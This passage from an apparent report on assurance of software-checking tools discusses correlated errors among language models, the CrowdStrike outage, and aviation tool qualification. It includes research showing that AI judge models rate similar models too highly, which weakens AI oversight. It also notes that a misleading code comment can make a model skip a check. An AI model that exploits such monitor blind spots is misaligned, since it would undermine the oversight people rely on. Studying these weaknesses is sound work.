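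Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied this idea to finding faults and illustrated it with an experiment on railway signalling software. After training, 27 students checked code by reading it and 36 tested how the programs behaved, with both groups looking for the same 16 planted faults. The researchers used the share of students who missed each fault to calculate how many faults different pairs of checks would miss.

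| Checks | Faults that escape | Prediction from independence |
|---|---|---|
| One code check | 42.6% | – |
| One round of testing | 48.3% | – |
| Two code checks | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Two rounds of testing | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One of each | 18.9% | 20.6% |

One code check and one round of testing did better than two code checks, even though testing was the weaker method. The two methods tended to miss different faults. One fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code checkers, while another escaped 19% of the testers and 78% of the code checkers.

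Mixing methods can help even when their misses overlap as much as chance would predict. In one of the two signalling programs, the misses of code checkers and testers overlapped slightly more than that, and the mixed pair still beat two code checks. But a sufficiently poor second method would be worse than repeating a good one. The experiment was small, and its subjects were students looking for planted faults, so the percentages may not apply to professional engineers. The reasoning behind the result is more general, and the experiment is some of the best available evidence that mixing methods is worthwhile.

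A company that wants a second check should therefore choose it more for how it works than for who sells it. For example, a merchant who bought a second card-security scan from another vendor still had the shop tested only from outside.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge gives some idea of what AI adds to a conventional tool. The seven AI systems together found 22 planted faults that an ordinary fuzzer missed, and the counts imply that the fuzzer found only two that all seven systems missed. A company would therefore have gained much more from adding all seven systems to a fuzzer than from adding a fuzzer to all seven systems, though a company is unlikely to have all seven.

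Industry has been divided about whether such variety is worth the money. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Airbus used differently written software in the flight controls of several airliners. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. Aviation guidelines let a manufacturer claim credit for using diverse software but require it to demonstrate the benefit. If a bank wants to cut its manual review because it has bought a second scanner, a financial supervisor could likewise ask it to demonstrate the benefit.

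### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with N-version programming again. It is just as easy to have several models check the same code. The gain depends on how much the models' errors differ, and the largest measurements of this come from multiple-choice tests.

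In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used results from two public leaderboards, one run by the AI company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If models chose wrong answers at random |
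|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because a good multiple-choice question has a tempting wrong answer that people would also pick more often than chance. But this cannot explain why some pairs of models agreed much more than others. On the Hugging Face questions, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and about 8 points higher for two built on the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was about 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13 or 14 points higher on Helm.

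Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A bank that bought scanners based on those models might have received the same check twice, as a merchant would have with two of the card scanners.

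These figures describe which wrong answer two models give when both are wrong. A scanner that overlooks a flaw isn't choosing between wrong answers, so the important figure for assurance is how often two scanners overlook the same flaw. In an experiment that comes closer to measuring this, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. The errors of two models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This may be too high, because any oddity in the researchers' ratings would show up as an error that all the models shared.

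They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked one of the models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Not all of these rejections were mistakes, since good models should agree that some applicants are unsuitable. Some firms will also have agreed because they picked the same model. Still, an applicant whom one model had wrongly rejected could not count on the other 19 firms' decisions being independent.

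### Model judges and the trend towards similarity

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that is easier to apply to scanners. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. The researchers corrected for this with a measure of the form

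similarity = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. In the example with easy and hard faults, the two checkers both find the same 67.2% of faults and both miss another 7.2%, so they agree on 74.5%, allowing for rounding. Independent checkers of the same accuracy would agree on 68%, so the score is about 0.2. The full measure, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

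Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to judge, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for those models' accuracy. One judge, from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger model from Meta as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Meta model 51%.

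A judge model that shares an error with the model it is grading will mark that error as correct. Kim and colleagues found this pattern and recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers. The problem affects ordinary scanning as well as automated audits of AI systems. If a company uses a second model to decide which of a scanner's alarms are real, and that model is similar to the scanner, it may confirm the scanner's false alarms and miss the same faults.

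More accurate models also made more similar errors. Goel and colleagues found this by sorting 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each one only with models from other developers in the same group. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions explained little of it. The researchers did not establish a cause, and they tested the models only on multiple-choice questions.

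The models in both studies are old by the standards of late 2026, and neither study tested them on finding vulnerabilities. If the trend has continued, companies that choose the best scanners will get scanners that miss similar flaws. The little direct evidence from vulnerability detection is more encouraging. GPT-5 missed some flaws that the weaker GPT-4.1 had found, and people using other AI tools found flaws in curl that Mythos had missed. So even an older model can find flaws that a newer one misses, although some of the difference may be chance variation between runs.

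### When everyone adopts the better tool

A requirement affects many companies at once, so a tool that improves each company's decisions might still make the overall result worse. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that this can happen in hiring. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own interviewers or buy a ranking from a somewhat more accurate algorithm. The firms choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

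If both firms buy the algorithm's ranking, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own interviewers would have assessed the remaining candidates afresh and might have corrected one of the algorithm's mistakes. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its competitor does, so both adopt it, but the two people they hire are worse on average than if both had used interviewers.

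The losses in their examples are small. In one, the total value of the people hired was about 4% lower. In another, with three firms, each firm's result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. There was no loss when the algorithm was much more accurate than the interviewers, and under one common model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking made no difference. A follow-up, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), puts an upper limit on how large the losses can be in a broader hiring market and concludes that the phenomenon does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

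The model also assumes that the interviewers' errors are independent. If some candidates are hard for everyone to judge, as some inputs were for Knight and Leveson's programmers, a fresh assessment will correct fewer mistakes than the model predicts.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's central assumption is that only one firm can hire a given candidate. Most vulnerability scanning involves no such competition, because one bank's discovery of a flaw in its own software takes nothing away from another bank. If every bank switches to a scanner with higher recall and works as carefully as before, every bank will have fewer flaws. Their result is therefore a poor argument against banks using a common scanner on their own code.

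The hiring model is more relevant to software that many companies share. If five companies scan the same open-source library with the same tool and report what they find, the second company's scan adds little, much as the second firm in the model has to rely on a list the first has already used.

### The case for a common tool

Even when companies share software, one good tool can find more flaws than several poor ones. Suppose the five companies' common scanner finds 80% of the library's flaws. If each company instead had its own scanner that found 50%, the five together would find 97% if their errors were independent. But suppose half the flaws are easy, so that each of these scanners finds 90% of them, and half are hard, so that each finds 10%. Together the five scanners would then find almost all the easy flaws but only 41% of the hard ones, or about 70% overall, so the companies would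 be better off sharing the good scanner. Anyone who assumes independent errors will overestimate the value of using different scanners.

A common tool also lets the vendor correct a blind spot for everyone at once. When somebody discovers a type of flaw that the tool misses, the vendor can update the tool, and every customer can rescan its old releases. If a hundred banks used a hundred different tools, many of the vendors might never hear of the problem.

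The drawback is that banks sharing a scanner all miss the same flaws. Suppose 100 banks have each written code with the same type of flaw. If each bank has its own scanner with an independent 30% chance of missing it, about 30 banks will remain exposed, and there will almost never be more than 50. If they all use a common scanner with a 20% chance of missing that type of flaw, 20 banks will remain exposed on average, but the actual number will be either zero or 100. A single bank would prefer the common scanner, but a supervisor responsible for the whole financial system might not, because customers can move their business if a few banks are under attack but not if all of them are. The CrowdStrike outage showed how far a failure in one shared product can spread.

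An attacker may also be able to buy the shared scanner and test it until they find a type of flaw it doesn't report. The vendor can fix this gap quickly only if a defender finds it too, which is less likely if all defenders use the same scanner.

A regulator could get most of the benefits of both approaches by letting firms share the best tool and requiring a few of them each year to have the same code checked by a different method, such as manual testing by hired specialists. The vendor would receive every flaw that the second check found and the tool had missed, and could update the tool for everyone. The regulator could count how many planted or later-discovered flaws had escaped both methods. This count would be more useful than a separate recall figure for each method, because the regulator would not have to assume that the two methods' misses were independent.

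## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that made their Windows computers crash and fail to restart. The file updated Falcon, an endpoint security product that watches an organisation's laptops, servers and other devices for signs of attack. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*).

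The damage was large because Falcon's customers include many large organisations. Airlines cancelled about 3,000 flights and delayed 11,800 others, hospitals cancelled operations, and some emergency call centres were disrupted, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the outage hit a quarter of Fortune 500 companies and caused $5.4 billion in losses. Representative Eric Swalwell cited these figures at a congressional hearing two months after the outage (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). TechRadar's *UK finance regulator wants businesses to better prepare for IT meltdowns* gives estimated losses of $1.94 billion for health care and $1.15 billion for banking.

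The outage came from a faulty file of patterns that CrowdStrike's engineers had written, not from the AI models in Falcon. The outage is still relevant to AI tool requirements because CrowdStrike trusted an automated check that had a gap, and because so many organisations ran the same product.

### How the file passed every check

The part of Falcon that runs on each computer is called the sensor. CrowdStrike occasionally releases new versions of the sensor's code, and between versions it sends out small files of patterns that describe attackers' latest techniques. In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. A definitions file listed 21 fields for these patterns, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare them with, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*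 (2024).

The mismatch did no harm while field 21 contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the sensor did not need to look up a value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new patterns, one of which had a specific criterion in field 21. Sensors that received that pattern tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20, and read memory beyond the end of the list. Such a mistake usually crashes only the program that makes it, but Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the whole computer crashed. Falcon also loads early in startup, so the computer crashed again when it restarted.

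CrowdStrike had several opportunities to catch the mismatch:

| Check | Date | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Building the sensor | By February | Nothing compared the number of fields with the number of values |
| 12 automated test cases | By February | Field 21 always contained a wildcard |
| Stress test | 5 March | The test pattern matched any value |
| Release of four earlier patterns | March and April | Field 21 always contained a wildcard |
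| Automated validator | 19 July | It checked the patterns against the definitions file, which listed 21 fields |

Most of these checks had the same gap, so they provided much less evidence than their number suggests, and more tests with a wildcard in field 21 would have added nothing. The validator did check the new pattern, but it used the same definitions file as the pattern's writers, so it could only confirm that the pattern fitted the definition. Running one pattern with a specific criterion in field 21 on a real sensor would probably have exposed the mistake in February.

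CrowdStrike didn't run the July patterns on a sensor before releasing them. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike (2024) said it based its decision partly on the testing done before the first release in March. This looks like false confidence, since the March tests had not covered what was new in July. It is weaker evidence of automation bias, because nobody knows whether the engineers would have tested the patterns more thoroughly without a validator.

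Microsoft's certification programme did not prevent the outage either. It tests each new version of the sensor with the pattern files current at the time, so it could not cover a pattern that CrowdStrike released months later.

### Why recovery took so long

CrowdStrike sent the file to all its customers at once. As far as Patrick McKenzie, a writer on financial infrastructure, could tell, customers had no way to review or reject it. McKenzie's *Talking to the Bank of England about systemic risk and systems engineering* notes that CrowdStrike corrected the problem in about 87 minutes, but banks took most of the working day or longer to recover. Many of the engineers who should have repaired the computers could not use their own. By 29 July about 99% of Windows sensors were back online.

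According to McKenzie, the Wall Street Journal named five of the ten largest US banks as affected. At one very large bank, tellers could not log in all day. Trading desks at the largest banks had much less trouble. McKenzie thinks this may be because traders had resisted installing software that could slow them down. If so, the departments that had complied best with the security policy had the most trouble.

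Using a different product did not fully protect a bank. Customers who could not withdraw cash from the big banks went to smaller ones, and some small banks in Chicago ran out by 10 a.m. without knowing why. Websites and electronic payments mostly kept working, so McKenzie considers the outage a near miss. These accounts come partly from unnamed sources and McKenzie's own attempts to withdraw cash. *CrowdStrike outage*, by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports "minimal consumer harm" at the firms the FCA regulates. McKenzie disputes this, but mostly with American examples, so the FCA may be right about the UK and McKenzie about the US.

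### Did regulation cause the concentration?

McKenzie argues in *Why the CrowdStrike bug hit banks hard* that bank supervision pushed American banks towards Falcon without requiring it. US bank examiners share a handbook that tells banks to defend against malware and lists a dozen methods they "should consider". Banks often hire consultants to write the required risk analysis, and the consultants recommend endpoint monitoring because it gives examiners a clear answer. CrowdStrike makes the purchase easy by supplying text that explains which of the examiners' concerns Falcon addresses.

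CrowdStrike's marketing supports the last step. The company's *Financial Services FAQ*, which was online before the outage, advertises that Falcon meets all the card industry's requirements on malware and helps with the examiners' handbook. This shows that CrowdStrike expected compliance to matter to buyers, but it doesn't show how many would have chosen another product without the rules.

The rules required at most a type of tool, and some allowed alternatives. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), a White House budget office memorandum, set out how federal agencies should adopt endpoint detection and response, the type of tool to which Falcon belongs. It named no product, excluded the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and did not apply to airlines, hospitals or banks. Agencies could buy such tools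 through a federal programme of pre-approved products, according to FCW's *White House looks to step up endpoint monitoring* (2021). A list of approved products may narrow the choice even if the rule behind it favours none of them.

New York's financial regulator went further and required large firms to use endpoint detection unless their security chief approves an equivalent or better safeguard in writing, as WilmerHale's *NYDFS Finalizes Amendments to Cybersecurity Regulations* (2023) explains. But according to Wyrick Robbins' *Empire State of Security*, this requirement took effect on 1 May 2025, more than nine months after the outage. The rule could have contributed to the outage only if firms bought the tools early.

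The payment card industry's rules were in force before the outage and cover a wide range of businesses. WithPCI's *5.2.1 An anti-malware solution(s) is deployed on all system components* reproduces the requirement for anti-malware software on every system except those the company has evaluated and found not to be at risk. An alternative is whitelisting, which allows only approved programs to run. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Can application whitelisting be used to meet PCI DSS Requirement 5?* explains that many whitelisting products do not replace anti-virus software because they can't detect and remove malware. The rule therefore favours one method of defence but lets companies choose the vendor.

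Competition between vendors explains some of the concentration. CrowdStrike had the largest share of the endpoint security market in 2023, at only 17.7%, and McKenzie counts at least four providers. In McKenzie's account, the vendors' sales teams specialised by industry, and CrowdStrike's became very good at selling to American banks. A market can therefore look competitive worldwide while most of the large firms in one industry use the same product.

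The number of affected banks is only weak evidence that banks were more concentrated than other large companies. If each of the ten largest banks had independently had a 25% chance of being affected, the same as a Fortune 500 company, there would have been about an 8% chance of five or more being affected. Airlines and hospitals also had serious disruption, although they have different supervisors.

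No study appears to separate the effect of security rules from that of ordinary market leadership. New York's rule may make such a study possible, because it applies only to firms above a certain size. Researchers could compare firms just above the threshold with firms just below it, before and after May 2025. If the larger firms moved towards the same few vendors and the smaller ones did not, that would be good evidence that the rule concentrated the market.

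So far, there is a stronger case that rules increased the number of computers running endpoint monitoring software than that they determined which brand companies chose. McKenzie points out that large companies employ people to find devices without this software and install it. Telling an auditor that every computer runs Falcon is also easier than justifying each exception. A rule that demands complete coverage can therefore leave a company with no working computers when its product fails, even if other companies in the industry use different products.

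### Changes since the outage

CrowdStrike corrected the immediate fault within weeks. It made the sensor supply all 21 values, added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and created tests that put a specific criterion in every field. It also began testing every new pattern before release and hired two outside companies to review its code and processes.

The most important change was staged release. CrowdStrike now sends new patterns to a small group of computers and watches for problems before sending them to more. Customers can also choose when and where to install them. Schneier on Security's *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* suggests releasing such an update to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. A first stage of 1% would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The essay argues that companies skip staged release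 because it is expensive and they expect to get away without it, which would explain the outage without reference to regulation. It adds that a proper staged release can take months for complex software, but this fault crashed computers so quickly that a pause of a few hours would probably have revealed it.

A similar failure had occurred in 2007, when a faulty update from the security company Symantec crashed its customers' computers. According to Swalwell's statement at the hearing, Symantec responded by releasing updates in stages, adding an automatic way to restore a working system, and moving code out of the kernel. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for its pattern files 17 years later. A company may learn from its own public failure without its competitors changing their practices.

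Microsoft told the Wall Street Journal that an understanding with the European Commission prevented it from keeping security products out of the kernel, because it sells security software itself and could reserve kernel access for its own products. McKenzie notes that the Commission disputed this account. In September 2024 Microsoft met with security companies to discuss safer updates and ways for their products to do more outside the kernel. CrowdStrike had written in August that Windows still needed significant work before a robust security product could work without a kernel driver.

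The FCA now advises firms to test updates before installing them and to consider releasing them in phases. It also notes that some firms have considered using a mixture of operating systems. Testing and phasing updates may be hard to reconcile with the card industry's requirement that anti-malware software update automatically. WithPCI's *5.3.1 The anti-malware solution(s) is kept current via automatic updates* includes an instruction to assessors to check that malware definitions "have been promptly deployed". If a shop waits a day to see whether an update crashes other firms' computers, its assessor might not consider that prompt.

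Banks had also underestimated their dependence on CrowdStrike. Their risk teams had not generally classed it as a critical vendor, according to *CrowdStrike outage spurs rethink on 'critical' vendors*. The security chief of a large global bank said banks see such companies "as utilities and never think of them going down". Some people in the industry wanted US regulators to designate technology firms whose failure could threaten financial stability.

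The FCA's *Operational resilience* explains that in Britain, the FCA and the Bank of England, including its Prudential Regulation Authority, have begun jointly overseeing critical third parties. These are suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. New requirements take effect on 18 March 2027 and are meant to help the FCA understand incidents. In the United States, Thompson (2024), the senior Democrat on the House committee, warned at a hearing of the "inherent risks created by vendor concentration", but the warning placed no duty on banks or their suppliers.

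### Shared failures and shared blind spots

The CrowdStrike outage was a shared failure, in which a tool stops working or does damage at many organisations at once. Customers knew within minutes that something was wrong. A shared blind spot, in which the tool appears to work but misses the same attack or flaw at every organisation using it, can go unnoticed for longer. If Falcon had failed to recognise a new type of attack, customers would have seen no alarms, as on a day without attacks, and the gap could have remained until someone noticed stolen data.

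A blind spot can also turn into a failure. The mismatch in Falcon went unnoticed for about five months and caused a shared failure only when the July patterns were released. According to CrowdStrike, the fault did not allow anyone to write to memory at will. If it had, an attacker who found it first would have had good reason to keep it secret.

Staged releases protect mainly against shared failures. CrowdStrike says early stages may reveal crashes, surges in false alarms and performance problems. A pattern that fails to match the attack it describes causes none of these, so it can pass through every stage and reach all customers. Staging also slightly weakens protection for customers who receive a good pattern last, because attackers have more time to use the new technique on them.

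With a scanner that only reads a copy of a bank's code, the main danger is that it misses flaws without the bank noticing, and the outage is a poor guide to that danger. The scanner cannot crash the tellers' computers, and if its supplier withdraws the model, as Anthropic did in June 2026, the bank will notice when the next scan fails to run. If a supervisor responds to the outage by asking banks to have a backup supplier, that will help them keep scanning, but the backup may miss the same flaws.

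The outage is a closer comparison for AI tools that change software without a person approving each change. SEBI has asked Indian firms to plan for automated repair as well as detection. If hundreds of brokers let the same tool install its own repairs overnight, one bad repair could stop them all from trading the next morning. Installing each repair on a few machines first would limit that damage, but a repair that leaves the flaw open without breaking anything would still pass this test. To catch it, someone would have to attack the repaired program to check that the flaw was gone.

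## Aviation's rule that a tool must be qualified before it counts

In July 2024 CrowdStrike relied on an automated validator instead of testing its new patterns on a real computer. An aircraft software company may also let a tool replace a check, but it must first show that the tool is reliable enough for the job, a process engineers call tool qualification.

The rule comes from DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software that the American standards body RTCA published in December 2011. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify a tool. Manufacturers can use both to satisfy the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) under *AC 20-115D* (2017), and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has matching guidance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. Neither standard is law, so a manufacturer may propose another way to show that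 its software is safe, but the FAA expects a manufacturer that uses the standards to follow every part that applies.

### Extra checks and credited checks

A manufacturer must qualify a tool if nobody verifies the tool's output and the manufacturer uses the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate work that DO-178C requires. A tool that plays no part in showing compliance needs no qualification, according to *FTP 1055*, a topic paper from the industry group Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS). So a manufacturer can run any tool as an extra check on top of the required work. It needs evidence about the tool only when the tool becomes a credited check, meaning that people do less of the required work because of it.

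Qualification under DO-178C is meant to ensure that a tool gives at least as much confidence as the work it replaces. This is close to the break-even test with *k* at zero, where the tool must lead to more fixes than the people it replaces.

### Three criteria and five levels

DO-178C grades software from Level A, whose failure could be catastrophic, down to Level D, whose failure would have minor effects. The tool qualification level (TQL) depends on this grade and on which of three criteria the tool meets:

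- Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, such as code generators, because they could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 covers tools that automate a check and could miss an error, if the manufacturer also uses the result to justify cutting other checks or some development work.
- Criterion 3 covers tools that could miss an error but replace only the check that they automate.

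LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, from a vendor of testing tools, gives the levels. TQL-1 is the strictest.

| | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The bottom row is surprisingly lenient. A tool can replace human review of the most critical software on an aircraft and still need only the lowest level of qualification. The rule allows this because other checks, especially testing, remain in place and may catch what the tool misses. This is sensible if the tool and the other checks tend to find different faults, as the code checkers and testers did in the railway signalling experiment.

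At TQL-5, the manufacturer writes down what it needs the tool to do, tests that it does so, and records the version and any known problems. It doesn't need to know how the vendor built the tool. At TQL-1, the vendor must develop the tool about as rigorously as Level A flight software, with evidence on its requirements, design, code and testing. From TQL-1 to TQL-4, any tools used to build or verify the tool must also be qualified if nobody verifies their output, as FAS's *FTP1009* explains. The boundary between the levels is not perfectly clear, because according to *FTP1015*, one paragraph of DO-330 requires a summary of the qualification work only at TQL-1 to TQL-4, while a table in DO-330 lists it for TQL-5 too.

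### One analyser in four roles

Suppose a company is writing Level A flight-control software under a coding standard with 100 rules, one of which bans functions that call themselves. Engineers check every line by hand against all 100 rules. The company then buys a static analyser that can check 80 of the rules and runs it every night. The engineers still check all 100, so the analyser is an extra check and needs no qualification.

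A year later, the company wants its engineers to check only the 20 rules that the analyser can't. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that developers must qualify a tool if they rely on its output without full manual verification. The analyser now meets criterion 3, so it needs TQL-5. The company writes small programs that break each of the 80 rules and others that obey them, and runs the analyser on both. If the analyser misses functions that call themselves through a second function, the company can document that limit and have engineers check for such cases.

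Next, the company argues that it can drop some tests with extreme inputs because the analyser has found no way for the program to divide by zero. This use of the analyser meets criterion 2 and needs TQL-4, so the company now has to obtain some evidence of how the vendor developed it. If the analyser also repaired the code and nobody reviewed the repairs, it would meet criterion 1 and need TQL-1. SEBI has asked Indian firms to plan for automated repair but has not set a comparable condition.

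The same program can therefore need no qualification or the strictest kind, depending on what people stop doing. The rule's weakness is in the first stage, where the engineers may still sign for all 100 rules but read less carefully for the 80 that the analyser covers. The company would then be relying on an unqualified tool without admitting it, and perhaps without knowing it. American radiologists were in a similar position with CAD, which they were supposed to use only after a complete unaided reading.

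### How carmakers rate their tools

Rapita Systems, another vendor of testing tools, points out that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, also requires evidence about a tool that replaces a manual process when nobody reviews its output. But the carmaker has to judge how likely someone is to notice the tool's mistakes.

It first decides whether an error by the tool could introduce a fault into a safety-related part or leave one undetected. If so, it rates its confidence in preventing or detecting that error as high, medium or low. High confidence puts the tool at tool confidence level 1, which requires no qualification. Medium confidence puts it at level 2, and low at level 3. The nightly analyser would be at level 1 while engineers checked every rule. Once they stopped, its rating would depend on how well later tests could reveal what it had missed.

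This is more flexible than aviation's table, but a company can avoid work by being optimistic about *k*. Developers who trust human reviewers to catch the errors a static analyser misses might put the analyser at level 1 without checking whether the reviewers actually catch them.

ISO 26262 also accepts a record of successful use as one kind of evidence. Such a record is more convincing for a compiler, which translates code into instructions for the computer, than for a tool that looks for faults. This is because a badly translated program will often misbehave, while a fault that the tool missed may go unnoticed.

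### Putting forward a language model

There appears to be no published case of a company qualifying an AI-based verification tool under DO-330. A company that wanted to replace its engineers' review with a language model would first have to write testable requirements for the model. Nobody can write a complete set of tests for "find all vulnerabilities". A requirement such as "report every function that calls itself" can be tested, but a conventional analyser can already do that easily. Language models are most useful for faults that people can't specify in advance, such as code that doesn't do what its comments describe.

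The model's output may also vary between runs. A conventional analyser that finds a planted fault once will normally find it every time, so one test is enough. If a language model found the fault in 20 runs out of 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take 299 runs without a miss, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The model's settings could be fixed so that it always gave the same answer to the same input, but a trivial change to the code being checked might still produce a different answer.

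New versions of a tool would create further work. DO-330 requires controls to ensure developers use the qualified version. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the conventional verification program of that name, notes that each release that changes the program's capabilities may need requalification. Bhagat and Jingar (2013), in *Impact of DO-178C on Software Tool Qualification*, explored how companies can reuse an earlier qualification by analysing the impact of each change. If a vendor changes only the layout of an analyser's reports, there is little need to retest how the analyser finds faults. But retraining a language model can affect anything it does, and engineers have no reliable way to tell which abilities have stayed the same. The company would need to keep a frozen copy of the model, which is easy if the model runs on the company's own computers but depends on the vendor if it runs on the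 vendor's.

The company also cannot test every possible input. A language model's output depends on the comments in code as well as the instructions, so a comment such as "length already checked" might cause the model to overlook a missing check. The company could limit its claim to, say, C functions of under 200 lines written to one coding standard. It would then have to show that its planted faults resembled the real faults in such code, which is difficult because nobody has a complete list of the real ones.

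A conventional tool could do the part of the job that needs qualification. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT 4.0 were given plain-language requirements and C code, and ESBMC, a conventional tool, did the checking. The material came from a set of Lockheed Martin problems, including one with a 122-line monitor that stops errors from spreading between redundant signals. If a language model translates a requirement into a statement that ESBMC can check, an engineer only has to confirm that the translation is right, because a wrong one could lead ESBMC to prove the wrong thing. But ESBMC isn't ready either, since the survey of ESBMC describes tool qualification as the most significant of five remaining areas of certification work.

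### What EASA and the FAA have proposed

EASA (2026) applied aviation's existing principle to AI tools in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It wrote that a tool may not need qualification if its output is fully and independently verified, but that an organisation that relies on the output without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA also warned that people may trust AI too much and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The paper does not explain how a company could qualify a language model.

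EASA's more detailed proposals have not filled that gap. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, draft specifications for trustworthy AI written in response to the EU AI Act. The draft covers some types of machine learning and leaves generative AI, including language models, for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It also excludes AI verification tools without independent human checks, according to a drone-rules blog, 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*. If the blog is right, the draft leaves out the tools that would need qualification.

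EASA (2026) then released a new version of its non-binding AI concept paper for comment by 12 August. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the opening chapters, reports that the concept paper brings language models into scope and cautiously allows off-the-shelf models in less critical uses. EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of such systems, so developers would define the conditions in which a system will work and manage the remaining uncertainty. Guidance specifically for tools may come later. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as a separate line of work for 2024 to 2027.

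The FAA has set out principles but little detail. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes designers responsible for how their AI performs. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. A frozen language model would be learned AI, which should be easier to assess. The FAA also wants to use AI in developing and testing aircraft systems. It planned a policy statement asking applicants to disclose their use of AI, even for developing documents, according to Urban Air Mobility News.

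The consultancy JDA Solutions writes in *BWB and AI* that no FAA rule or advisory circular covers aircraft designs produced with AI. It expects that such designs will have to meet the existing requirements. In November 2026 the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said that the agency was looking at AI for its certification projects (Daleo 2026, *Bedford*). If both the manufacturer and the regulator use language models to check the same evidence, they may overlook the same problems.

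Standards bodies may provide a method sooner. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a set of workshop slides from June, lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also lists ED-324/ARP6983, a joint European and American aviation standard on AI that its developers planned to publish at the end of 2026.

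### Objections to qualification

Qualifying a tool takes time and money. A company can reduce both by qualifying only the functions it uses, and vendors such as Parasoft sell kits that automate much of the testing. Even so, a company that has qualified one version has a reason to keep using it after a better one comes out. This does little harm if the tool checks coding rules that rarely change, but it would be a serious drawback for a bank's vulnerability scanner, because attackers could exploit new vulnerabilities before the bank had qualified a version that detects them.

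Qualification also shows only that a tool meets its stated requirements, and those requirements may not cover the faults that matter. If CrowdStrike had required its validator only to check patterns against the definitions file, the validator could have passed qualification and still let the faulty pattern through. Writing the requirement down might have prompted somebody to ask which faults a trial on a real computer would catch that the validator couldn't, but this is far from certain.

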